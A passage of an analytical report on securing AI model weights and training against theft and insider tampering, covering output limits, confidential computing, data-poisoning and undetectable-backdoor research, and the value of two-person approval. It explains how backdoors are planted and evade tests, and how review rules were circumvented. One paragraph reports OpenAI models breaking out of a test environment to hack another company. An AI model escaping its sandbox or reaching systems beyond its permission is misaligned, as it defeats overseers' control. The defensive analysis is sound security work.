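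However, the thief may not need the whole terabyte. Models still work fairly well when each weight uses only 4 bits, so a compressed copy of a 16-bit model is a quarter of the size. In some models only part of the network handles each word, and a thief might get dangerous capabilities from a fraction of the weights. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the size in memory.

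| Output limit | Full 1 TB | Compressed copy, 250 GB | A tenth, 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour from one server | 285 years | 71 years | 29 years |
| 1 GB a month for each of 50 people | 20 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the model's size a year (SL4) | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

The monthly quotas look too generous. An attacker with 50 accounts could steal 60% of a 1 TB model in a year, although RAND elsewhere suggests keeping the total for this kind of access below 1% a year. A state could also easily wait two months. A company using quotas would need fewer accounts, much smaller allowances, or monitoring that reliably detects when many researchers use up their allowances at once.

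At SL4, the limit covers every connection out of the protected site, including the one that serves customers. The company enforces it in hardware, for instance with a cable that can't carry data any faster, so an attacker who takes over the software cannot raise the limit. RAND gives 5% of the model's size per year as an example and says the right figure needs more research. For a 1 TB model, this is about 1.6 KB a second, or about 260 English words a second for all of the site's customers together, which a popular chatbot would immediately exceed.

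Compression could partly ease this problem because text generally compresses better than weights. The same number of bits could carry many more answers without letting the weights out any faster. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes that the most capable model never send out full text. Instead, it gives very short answers to questions from a weaker model outside the protected site, and the weaker model writes the reply. However, the experts disagreed about whether output limits work at all and about their harm to legitimate use.

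Output limits also rely on weights being much larger than the data that has to leave, so RAND accepts that they may stop working if small models become dangerous. They don't prevent distillation either, in which an attacker trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers, because that requires only ordinary output.

### Anthropic's egress bandwidth controls

Anthropic put a version of this idea into practice in May 2025, when it activated its Level 3 protections. They included "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls on the secure environments that hold its weights. The company described these controls as more unusual and experimental than its other measures.

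Anthropic wants rates low enough that an intruder would find it very difficult to take the weights before somebody detected the theft. A fairly loose limit could achieve this without delaying the theft by 285 years. At full speed, copying 800 GB takes eleven minutes, which leaves hardly any time to read an alert. A limit of 1.1 GB an hour would stretch the same theft to a month, yet it would be almost 3,000 times looser than 400 KB an hour. Anthropic gave no figure for its own limit, so outsiders cannot calculate how long stealing its models would take.

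To set a limit, Anthropic had to find out which data were leaving its systems and why, and this had already made suspicious traffic easier to detect. The company also sees the controls as preparation in case it one day has to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

The Level 3 protections do not cover "sophisticated insiders" or states that target Anthropic. The company defines sophisticated insiders as people who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Their requests go through Anthropic's two-party control, so the company's account supports the view that approval alone is too weak against a determined insider.

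### Confidential computing

Output limits slow a thief who sends weights over a network, but they do less against an administrator or a cloud provider's employee who can access the serving machine. Companies have long encrypted data on disk and in transit, but Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that this protection disappears when a model processes a prompt, which then sits unencrypted in memory. The model's weights are ordinarily unencrypted in memory as well.

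Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. The hardware can prove which software is running there, so a company can encrypt its weights and release the decryption key only to a machine that proves it is running the expected software.

The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, works this way. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the exchange:

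1. The serving program starts in the protected environment and asks a key broker for a challenge, which is a value that the broker will accept only once.
2. The processor signs an attestation, and so does the GPU if the policy requires it. The attestation ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a temporary transport key. A measurement is essentially a hash of the software.
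3. The broker checks the signatures and the certificates behind them, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the evidence is fresh.
4. If everything matches the conditions that the model's builder signed, the broker seals the decryption key so that only this running program can open it. If anything differs, the broker sends no key.

The single-use challenge stops an attacker from recording one machine's valid attestation and replaying it later from another. If an engineer changes the serving program so that it writes the weights to disk, the program's measurement changes and it gets no key.

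OPAQUE designed the standard for companies that let customers run a valuable model on the customers' own machines. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it "protects the model from the customer". In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, he says that the release decision comes before the model answers its first request and must still hold after software updates. The builder can withdraw access if the conditions change.

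The public demonstration proves much less than the design is meant to provide. According to Pogorelec, it runs the broker and the serving program together in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but do not cryptographically verify the GPU. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. That is better evidence, but a company would still have to test the machines it plans to use.

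The standard also provides no way to distinguish a genuine signing key from one an attacker has extracted from the chip. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing hardware, and OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved the problem. A state that gets hold of one approved machine might therefore forge the proof and receive the weights.

RAND's SL4 requirements call for a protected environment that resists physical attack, which GPU versions did not do in 2024. They also require the encryption key to be generated inside that environment and never leave it. A key broker does not meet the second requirement, because it supplies the key from outside. Anyone who can change the broker's release conditions can unlock the weights, so changes to those conditions need two approvers as much as changes to a deployment policy do.

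Attestation also doesn't show whether the approved program is safe. RAND wants the program to be audited and able to output only the model's response. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has started using confidential computing to hide customers' prompts from itself and from cloud providers. It plans to publish its serving software so outside auditors can check that the software doesn't leak data. Cohere's product is evidence that the technology has advanced since mid-2024, when RAND called it "not production-ready".

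### Work on SL4 and SL5 in 2026

RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5 achievable. Its document *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at leading AI companies falls short of SL5 and that, on present trends, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

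The task force published a first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The goal is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The contributors thanked in the draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief, but this doesn't commit either company to adopting it.

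The design has two nested zones. The outer zone is a network with no connection to the outside world, where researchers and AI systems run experiments. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models. Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave, and nobody can write code there interactively. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Each enclave occupies a single building, and larger transfers between enclaves must go on encrypted disks. This might be unworkable for a company that wants to train one model across several sites, which the draft lists as an open question.

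Even at this level, Thiergart and colleagues require dual authorization for critical operations on the weights, and at least one participant must come from the most thoroughly vetted group. Two authorized people must also be present at all times in the areas that house the protected network. The draft's reason for keeping these rules is that private companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as a government can, so they have more need to limit what one person can do. The draft also leaves open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5.

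Chips are a further obstacle. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory protection still depends partly on the main processor, and commercial suppliers generally exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Current designs also don't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak the weights. The draft urges AI companies to press chip makers for new security features now, because these take years to develop.

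Other researchers are working on the step from SL3 to SL4. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's output for signs of theft, because an attacker who controls a serving machine could hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. The goal is to make such a theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five-level approach to the methods that make models better. A competitor with the right methods could train a similar model without stealing any weights, though it would still need the data and computing power. An employee can give away one of these methods in a few lines of code or a short conversation, so an output limit such as 400 KB an hour would be useless. The report relies mainly on dividing the knowledge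 among people who each know only what they need.

Attackers may also improve faster than defences. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach the top level and warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers who have fewer resources. If he is right, a criminal group could soon carry out attacks that required a state agency in 2024, and a company that meets SL3 would be less safe than that rating implies.

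### Experts who thought SL3 enough, and experts who thought nothing was

RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would secure weights against every attacker, including the most capable states. If they are right, a company could avoid years of construction and considerable inconvenience. But these experts were endorsing much more than zero trust and a second approver, because SL3 includes interfaces that resist copying, caps on the number of people with access, and two independent layers of security.

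Others said that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND's list of attacks includes an armed break-in and a military takeover, and a slow network connection doesn't stop an attacker who physically removes the machines. This objection is a good reason to doubt promises about SL5, but it is a weaker argument against SL4, because the leading states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. A company that could stop standard operations would force an attacker to spend far more or choose another target.

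Public evidence can't settle whether approvals are too weak against the strongest attackers. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND reasonably concludes that its estimates may understate the threat. The same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether any particular defence has ever stopped such an attack.

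## Can a second person judge a change to data or weights?

Two-person control depends on the second person being able to notice when something is wrong, which is much harder with a new checkpoint or a hundred million documents of training data than with a few lines of code. An insider might only need a colleague to approve a change the colleague can't check. One reply is that the colleague can judge the change from the training recipe, the list of data sources, the provenance and the test results, which people can read, without having to read the weights.

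### Google's exception for machine learning code

Google exempts high-frequency data analysis and the iterative development of machine learning code from its usual code review. It says these cases "do not lend themselves well to human code reviews before deployment" and that alternative controls compensate for the missing review, but it doesn't name those controls. Lees and Chuvakin don't mention the exemption or the controls in their 2025 account of the same system.

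The exception covers code, which people can read. Google presumably made it for speed, since a researcher may change an experiment many times a day and can't wait for a colleague each time. More time wouldn't help a reviewer judge weights. Specialists can take a compiled program apart to see how it works, but as Chaudhuri and colleagues point out, they can only study a model by trying a small fraction of its possible inputs.

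Elsewhere, Google has described several controls that could be the alternatives. Its internal catalogue gives every version of a dataset or model a unique identifier. When a job loads data by that identifier, Google can trace the resulting model back to the exact version of the data. Google's *Best Practices for Protecting AI Training Data* lists checks on a job's configuration, filters that work while the job runs, and rules based on where the data came from. All of these can work without a person reading each change. But Google has not said that it relies on them in place of review, so outsiders can't tell how well they would stop an insider.

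### How little poison is enough

A reviewer of training data may have to find a very small change. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how small such a change can be. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice as many tokens per parameter.

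Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document had some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. There were 72 trained models in all, three for each combination of settings.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to plant a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would have been 260 million tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model.

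No reviewer could find the 250 poisoned documents by reading. At 250 words a minute, one person would need almost 1,500 years without a break to read 260 billion tokens. Sampling doesn't help much either. If all the documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the training set would contain about 155 million of them, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document.

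Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The extra clean examples would also give a reviewer more to read.

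The study's pre-training experiments didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team left open whether a more complex one, such as making an AI agent take a harmful action, would need more documents.

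### Follow-up studies in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested both open questions. They poisoned only the pre-training data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when a certain cue appeared.

When poison made up 0.1% of the training data, the backdoor survived. With the more effective of two kinds of cue, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the test requests, compared with 52% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 0.6-billion-parameter one. None of the five runs with 250 poisoned documents produced a working backdoor. A single run with 2,500 documents and the weaker cue succeeded on 1.4% of requests.

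An attacker can make a raw model produce gibberish with 250 documents, but probably needs far more to control a finished agent. In this experiment, 0.1% of the training data meant roughly half a million documents. If all the documents were of similar length, a reviewer who read 3,000 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document. The reviewer would also have to recognise it as poison, though, and the poisoned documents that worked best read like ordinary technical writing.

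Larger models may not always be more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes attempts to make models favour one name over another by planting text in public discussions. After fine-tuning, a model of 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. This experiment measured a general preference rather than a response to a hidden cue, and its models were mostly smaller than those of Hu and colleagues. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

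Ordinary tests didn't reveal the poison. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, against 58.3% for the clean model, and almost never produced the harmful command without the cue. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how a model's performance on clean text declines as the poisoned share *ε* grows. The decline was roughly proportional to a power of *ε*, so it approaches zero as *ε* does. They didn't test backdoors, and they used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, but their result suggests that a reviewer shouldn't expect a small amount of poison to lower a model's scores.

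Automated filters could reduce how much a person has to read, but they can miss poisoned examples. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset, then tried to find them with anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most versions of the filters found none of the poisoned examples, and the best version missed most of them.

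*TraceGuard* (2026) reports much better results for a filter on multimodal data. Across 19 poisoned datasets, the filter caught 98.4% of the poison on average, while three older filters averaged between 7% and 47%. It also flagged 5.4% of the clean data. A text filter with the same error rate would flag more than eight million clean documents out of 155 million. No second person could review that many, so the company would have to discard them unread.

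### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that better testing can't always solve the problem. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn a rejection into an approval by changing a small detail of the application, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

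Suppose *h* is an honestly trained model and *h′* is a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *D*, the difference

|Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h′*) = 1]|

is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. A negligible difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial, so the test does hardly better than a coin toss at telling the two models apart.

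Goldwasser and colleagues give two main ways to build such a backdoor, with different guarantees:

- **Against a tester who can only query the model.** The trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature in the input. Without the key, a tester can't find even one input on which the original and backdoored models disagree. This works with any model, provided that nobody can forge the signature. The guarantee doesn't cover a tester who examines the weights.
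- **Against a tester who has the weights and the training data.** The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers it needs with numbers that only look random. The proof covers a method called random Fourier features, which passes data through randomly chosen waves and fits a simple model to the result. It assumes that a mathematical problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard to solve. A similar proof, with a different assumption, covers random networks with one hidden layer.

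The theorem doesn't show that typical models contain backdoors or that tests miss the usual kinds. It also doesn't show that the construction against a tester with full access would work on a large language model, which has many layers, all of them trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept and leave other popular training methods as an open question. They also think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable. A reviewer therefore has good reason to run tests, but can't treat a clean result as proof that a skilled and dishonest trainer hasn't planted a backdoor.

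Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more encouraging result for a common kind of data poisoning. Kaneko considers backdoors in which the secret rule for recognising a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on the training examples. The proof is short:

1. The attacker trains a model on *m* labelled examples, and it learns which inputs are triggers.
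2. The training procedure has therefore learned the secret rule from *m* examples.
3. A defender with *m* examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to plant this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a learnable rule and 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models recognised new triggers with 86–94% accuracy and the defenders' models with 85–93%. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

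However, the defender needs a representative set of inputs that someone has labelled as triggers or non-triggers. A company might collect these after an incident, but a reviewer approving a release usually has none and may not suspect a backdoor. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as a dishonest trainer could.

### Three changes and what a reviewer could notice

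Whether reviewing the readable parts of a release is enough depends on who made the harmful change. In the cases below, someone swaps the approved checkpoint for another, an outside supplier gives an honest company poisoned data, or the person running the training tampers with it.

| What the reviewer examines | Swapped checkpoint | Poisoned supplier | Dishonest trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | No help, because the recipe hasn't changed | No help, because the recipe is sound | Reveals a suspicious setting, but not a departure from the recipe |
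| Change in data sources | No help | Reveals a new supplier or an unexplained change, but not poison from a trusted supplier | Reveals extra data only if the trainer recorded it |
| Provenance | Reveals the swap, because the hashes don't match | Everything is in order, though the record helps trace affected models later | Reveals tampering only if the trainer doesn't control the record |
| Evaluation results | Reveal a worse model, but probably not a backdoor | Probably miss a backdoor unless someone tests the trigger | Probably miss a backdoor, and may do so however good the tests are |

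A swapped checkpoint is the easiest case to judge. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention a demonstration in which somebody altered a popular model to spread misinformation and uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name. Software can check a checkpoint's signer and hash, so the second person only has to judge which training runs and signers the company should accept.

The reviewer's judgement matters more when a supplier's data has been poisoned. They can ask why the company needs a new supplier, who wrote the examples and why a routine update doubled the size of the dataset. Those questions could expose a careless attacker, but they are much less useful if someone has broken into a supplier the company has trusted for years.

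The reviewer could also ask for two small models, one trained with the supplier's data and one without. But in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor was far weaker in the smallest model than in the largest, so a small trial might miss a backdoor that works in the full-sized model. The testers would also have to guess the trigger to activate it.

A person can read all of a small fine-tuning dataset. At a minute per example, the 5,140 examples in the filter experiment would take about 86 hours, or roughly two working weeks. That could be worth the time for a dataset that gives a model its final behaviour. However, the reader might still miss the 100 poisoned examples, since the filters mostly missed them.

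A dishonest trainer is the hardest case because the recipe, data sources, provenance and scores can all look right. Even if an official training service runs the job, its administrators could interfere.

Two people can also protect the random numbers without understanding the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having several servers generate them jointly through a coin-flipping protocol. A simple version with two engineers could work like this:

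1. Each engineer picks a long random number, keeps it secret and publishes its hash.
2. After both hashes are public, each reveals the number, and the other checks it against the hash.
3. They add the numbers together and use the result to start the random number generator.

If either engineer chose honestly, the other couldn't have controlled the total. This prevents the trainer from choosing the random numbers, provided the training job uses them. The trainer could prove cryptographically that the job ran as agreed, but Goldwasser and colleagues say this takes considerably more work than the training.

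### Repeating the training run

In principle, a second team could repeat the whole training run and compare the weights, as two engineers can with some file conversions, but training is much harder to repeat.

The most obvious obstacle is cost, since fully repeating a training run takes as much computing as the original. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the 13-billion-parameter model in the 2025 poisoning study took about 2 × 10²² operations. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would take a hundred times as many.

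The second run also often gives different weights even when everyone is honest. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. Training splits large sums across many processors, and the order can depend on which processor finishes first. Each small difference affects the next update, so the two sets of weights grow further apart.

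Engineers can force a fixed order of operations, which is usually slower, but repeating a training run also requires the same software, hardware and data order. A second team can't repeat unrecorded steps, and Chaudhuri and colleagues describe training as a series of improvised steps that often leave no central record and may spread across several systems.

Comparing behaviour instead of weights doesn't fully solve this problem. Hu and colleagues trained each of their main poisoned models three times with different random seeds. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the more effective cue, the backdoor's final success rate ranged from 24% to 84%. If training runs that differ only in their random seed can vary this much in a hidden behaviour, a difference in behaviour between two models is weak evidence of tampering.

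Repeating only part of the run would take less compute. Long jobs save checkpoints, so a reviewer could pick a few intervals at random, restart each from its earlier checkpoint and see whether the result comes close to the later one. If a trainer tampered with one interval out of 100 and the reviewer repeated five, the chance of picking the tampered interval would be only 5%. A trainer who had to tamper with many intervals would run a real risk of being caught. However, the reviewer would have to allow for rounding differences, and a careful attacker might hide a small change within that allowance.

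### Trials with planted changes

The best way to settle the disagreement would be to plant harmful changes in realistic release requests and see how many the reviewers catch. Nobody seems to have published such a trial with human reviewers. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* comes closest, but it tested automated filters.

A useful trial would mix all three cases above with many ordinary requests, because reviewers who expect an attack look harder than usual. Some reviewers would see only the old and new hashes. Others would also see the provenance, the changes in data sources, the test results and a sample of the data. The organisers would count false alarms as well as catches, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every attack but also block every legitimate change.

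Even a fairly small trial could be informative. If reviewers missed all 30 planted changes in one category, their true detection rate for that category would very likely be below 10%, and a company would have little reason to rely on their judgement there. If reviewers with full information caught most of the poisoned suppliers and reviewers with only hashes caught none, companies would know that the second approver can help and what information the approval screen should show.

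## How much does a second approver reduce the risk?

How much a second approver reduces the risk depends on how many people hold access and how well they review. A simple probability model shows how the two interact. Its inputs are guesses, because companies don't publish how often their staff turn dishonest or lose control of their accounts, so the results are better for comparing arrangements than for predicting a breach.

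### A model with two inputs

Suppose *n* people at a company can release a model. Each has probability *p* of being compromised over a period such as a year, either by turning dishonest or by losing their account to an outsider. Assume for now that these events are independent, so one person's compromise doesn't make anyone else's more likely.

Without a two-person rule, one bad actor is enough to cause harm. The chance of having at least one is

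1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With the rule, and with colleagues who never approve a harmful request, an attack takes two bad actors. The risk falls by the chance of having exactly one, and becomes

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

Real colleagues sometimes approve things carelessly. If an honest colleague approves a harmful request with probability *r*, a lone bad actor succeeds that often, and the risk is

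1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − (1 − *r*)*np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

If *r* is 100%, the last term disappears and the company is back where it was without the rule.

With 20 people and *p* = 1%, the chance that all 20 stay honest is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, which leaves an 18.2% chance of at least one bad actor. The chance of exactly one is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or 16.5%. The remaining 1.7% is the chance of two or more.

| People with access | No rule | Rule, careful colleagues | Rule, *r* = 10% | Rule, *r* = 50% |
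|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% | 12.0% | 24.2% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 26.4% | 30.1% | 44.9% |

If colleagues are careful, requiring a second approver cuts the risk by a factor of about 11 for a group of 20 but only 2.4 for a group of 100, because a large group is quite likely to contain two bad actors. Shrinking the group from 20 to 10 roughly halves the risk without the rule and quarters it with the rule. RAND's caps of 100, 50 and 20 people on different kinds of access to weights are therefore much more useful to a company that also requires a second approver.

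A company with 100 people could instead require three approvals. With careful colleagues, that would lower the risk from 26.4% to 7.9%, about the same as keeping two approvals and halving the group. Halving the group is probably better where the work allows it, because a third approver delays every request.

For the group of 20, careless approval contributes more risk than pairs of bad actors once *r* exceeds about 10%, and more than four-fifths of the total risk at *r* = 50%. A company of this size with hurried reviewers therefore has reason to address careless approval first.

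A second approver also reduces the risk by a larger factor when *p* is lower. If better vetting and stronger logins brought *p* down to 0.1%, the risk for 20 people would be 2.0% without the rule and 0.02% with careful colleagues, a hundredfold difference.

The company can improve on these figures by having software choose the approver at random. If two of 20 people are working together, a request from one would then have a 1-in-19 chance of going to the accomplice. A requester who chooses the approver can keep asking colleagues until one approves. With *r* = 10% for each colleague, somebody who asks up to five has a 41% chance of getting an approval. Showing each approver any earlier refusals would make this harder.

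### Attacks that reach both people at once

The assumption of independence is the model's weakest point.

If a bad actor can bribe or persuade an honest colleague to collude one time in five, the effect is the same as *r* = 20%, and the risk for the group of 20 rises from 1.7% to 5.0%. But training people to review more carefully won't help against a colleague who has agreed to collude.

A flaw in software the whole group shares is worse, because it can let an attacker act as anyone in the group. Suppose an attacker has probability *c* of finding such a flaw in the laptops' management software, the login system or the approval tool. With 20 careful people, *c* = 1% raises the risk under the rule from 1.7% to 2.7%, and *c* = 5% raises it to 6.6%. More care or extra approvers from the same group cannot bring the risk below *c*.

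The two approvers may also share a device. An engineer who signs in on a colleague's workstation to approve something quickly gives any attacker on that workstation both approvals. Requiring each person to use their own managed laptop and hardware key deals with this case, but the laptops may still run the same software.

Attackers can also use one account to reach the next, because a message from a real colleague's account is much more convincing than one from a stranger. If taking over one account raised the chance of compromising each of the other 19 people's accounts from 1% to 10%, the attacker would get a second account 86% of the time. The rule would then mostly delay the attack rather than prevent it. The delay still has some value, because each extra account the attacker has to take over gives the security team another chance to notice.

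Stored passwords and keys connect accounts in a similar way. In July 2026, OpenAI said its own AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that they ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face and also got into OpenAI's systems, where they reached hundreds of stored secrets. If one store holds the credentials of both a requester and an approver, anyone who gets into it can make a request and approve it. Using keys that never leave each person's own hardware avoids this.

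### Experiments on code reviewers

Nobody knows *r* for changes to weights, but two controlled experiments offer estimates for code, which should be easier to judge.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people to review a Java program online. The program managed employees' holidays, was about 140 lines long and contained one of two planted flaws. Most participants were working developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers told the participants that the study was about code review, but not that it was about security.

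In one version, the program put a user's input straight into a database command. This is a textbook flaw called SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. Of the 80 people who saw this version, 52 (65%) found the flaw. In the other version, the program didn't check whether a number was negative, which a user could exploit. Only 14 of 66 people (21%) found this flaw. The fix is much the same in both cases, but the second flaw has no well-known pattern for a reviewer to recognise.

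The team then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 more people found the SQL injection and 7 more found the missing check. The other 60, or 41% of all participants, never found the flaw. People who reviewed code more often were more likely to find it the first time.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether instructions help reviewers find security flaws. They gave 150 people a 160-line Java program for registering users of a website, with two planted flaws. When a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log. It also protected passwords with MD5, a hash function known for years to be weak.

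One group received no special instructions. Another received a definition of a vulnerability and a request to focus on security. A third group received the same request and a general checklist with 22 items, and a fourth received the request and a shorter checklist with only items relevant to this program.

The request raised the share of people who found the password leak from 3% to 46%, and the share who noticed MD5 from 21% to 61%. Neither checklist added a significant improvement. People who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the leak.

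Those who missed a flaw often said they had been looking at other things, such as the structure of the code. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment". This assumption is a danger for two-person control, because a colleague who believes that an automated scan or the security team will catch anything serious has little reason to look closely, and the security team may be relying on the colleague.

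If a lone bad actor hid one of these flaws in a change, and *r* were equal to the share of reviewers who missed it, the model would give these results for a group of 20:

| Planted flaw | Instructions | Reviewers who found it | Risk with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | None about security | 52 of 80 (65%) | 7.5% |
| Missing check for negative numbers | None about security | 14 of 66 (21%) | 14.7% |
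| Password written to a log | None about security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 17.7% |
| Password written to a log | Focus on security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 10.6% |
| MD5 | None about security | 7 of 33 (21%) | 14.7% |
| MD5 | Focus on security | 25 of 41 (61%) | 8.1% |

The risk without the rule is 18.2%, so for the password leak, a reviewer who isn't thinking about security is hardly better than no reviewer. Asking the reviewer to think about security takes almost no effort and recovers a good part of the benefit. An approval screen could include this request, but it might lose its effect with repetition, which the experiment didn't test because each person did only one review.

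A colleague who knows the system might do better than the reviewers in these experiments. The participants were volunteers who didn't know the code, couldn't question its author and had nothing at stake beyond a small donation to charity. In 2022, only 165 of the 522 people who opened the experiment finished it.

The experiments could also overstate how well reviewers catch flaws, because both used short programs and the kind of flaws developers introduce by accident. A skilled insider would hide a flaw more carefully. Evidence from practice is not very reassuring either. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) examines defects that reviewers missed at Chromium OS, Google's operating system project. Braz and colleagues cite earlier research on Chromium, the related browser project, which found that only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

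Neither experiment covers requests for access, where the approver judges a person and their reason for asking. Questioning a request for the weights at two in the morning is easier than deciding whether 160 lines of Java are safe, but telling a plausible lie also takes less skill than hiding malicious code. Poisoned training data or weights can pass ordinary tests, so an approver who relies on inspecting changes to them probably does no better than the reviewers in these experiments.

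### Sabotage at xAI and ByteDance

Real incidents provide another kind of evidence, though they rarely come with enough detail to say exactly which control failed.

The xAI employee who changed Grok's prompt in February 2025 didn't ask anyone to confirm the change, so either xAI had no two-person rule for prompts or its software didn't enforce one. An enforced rule would very likely have helped, because the employee seems to have believed in the change and had no reason to disguise it from a reviewer.

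In May, xAI had a review rule and somebody got round it. According to the company's statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. If software had fully enforced the rule, the person would have needed a colleague who was awake and willing to approve the change. Outsiders don't know how the person avoided review, so they can't tell whether xAI's software had a gap or its procedure depended on people following it. In either case, *r* is 100% for anyone who knows how to avoid review.

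After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. This adds many more reviewers, but they may see a change only once it is live. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification both times (The Decoder, 2025). It could undo both changes quickly because they were only text, but it could not have undone a change to a training run as quickly.

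ByteDance confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). It then sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes a suit of this size against an intern as unusual.

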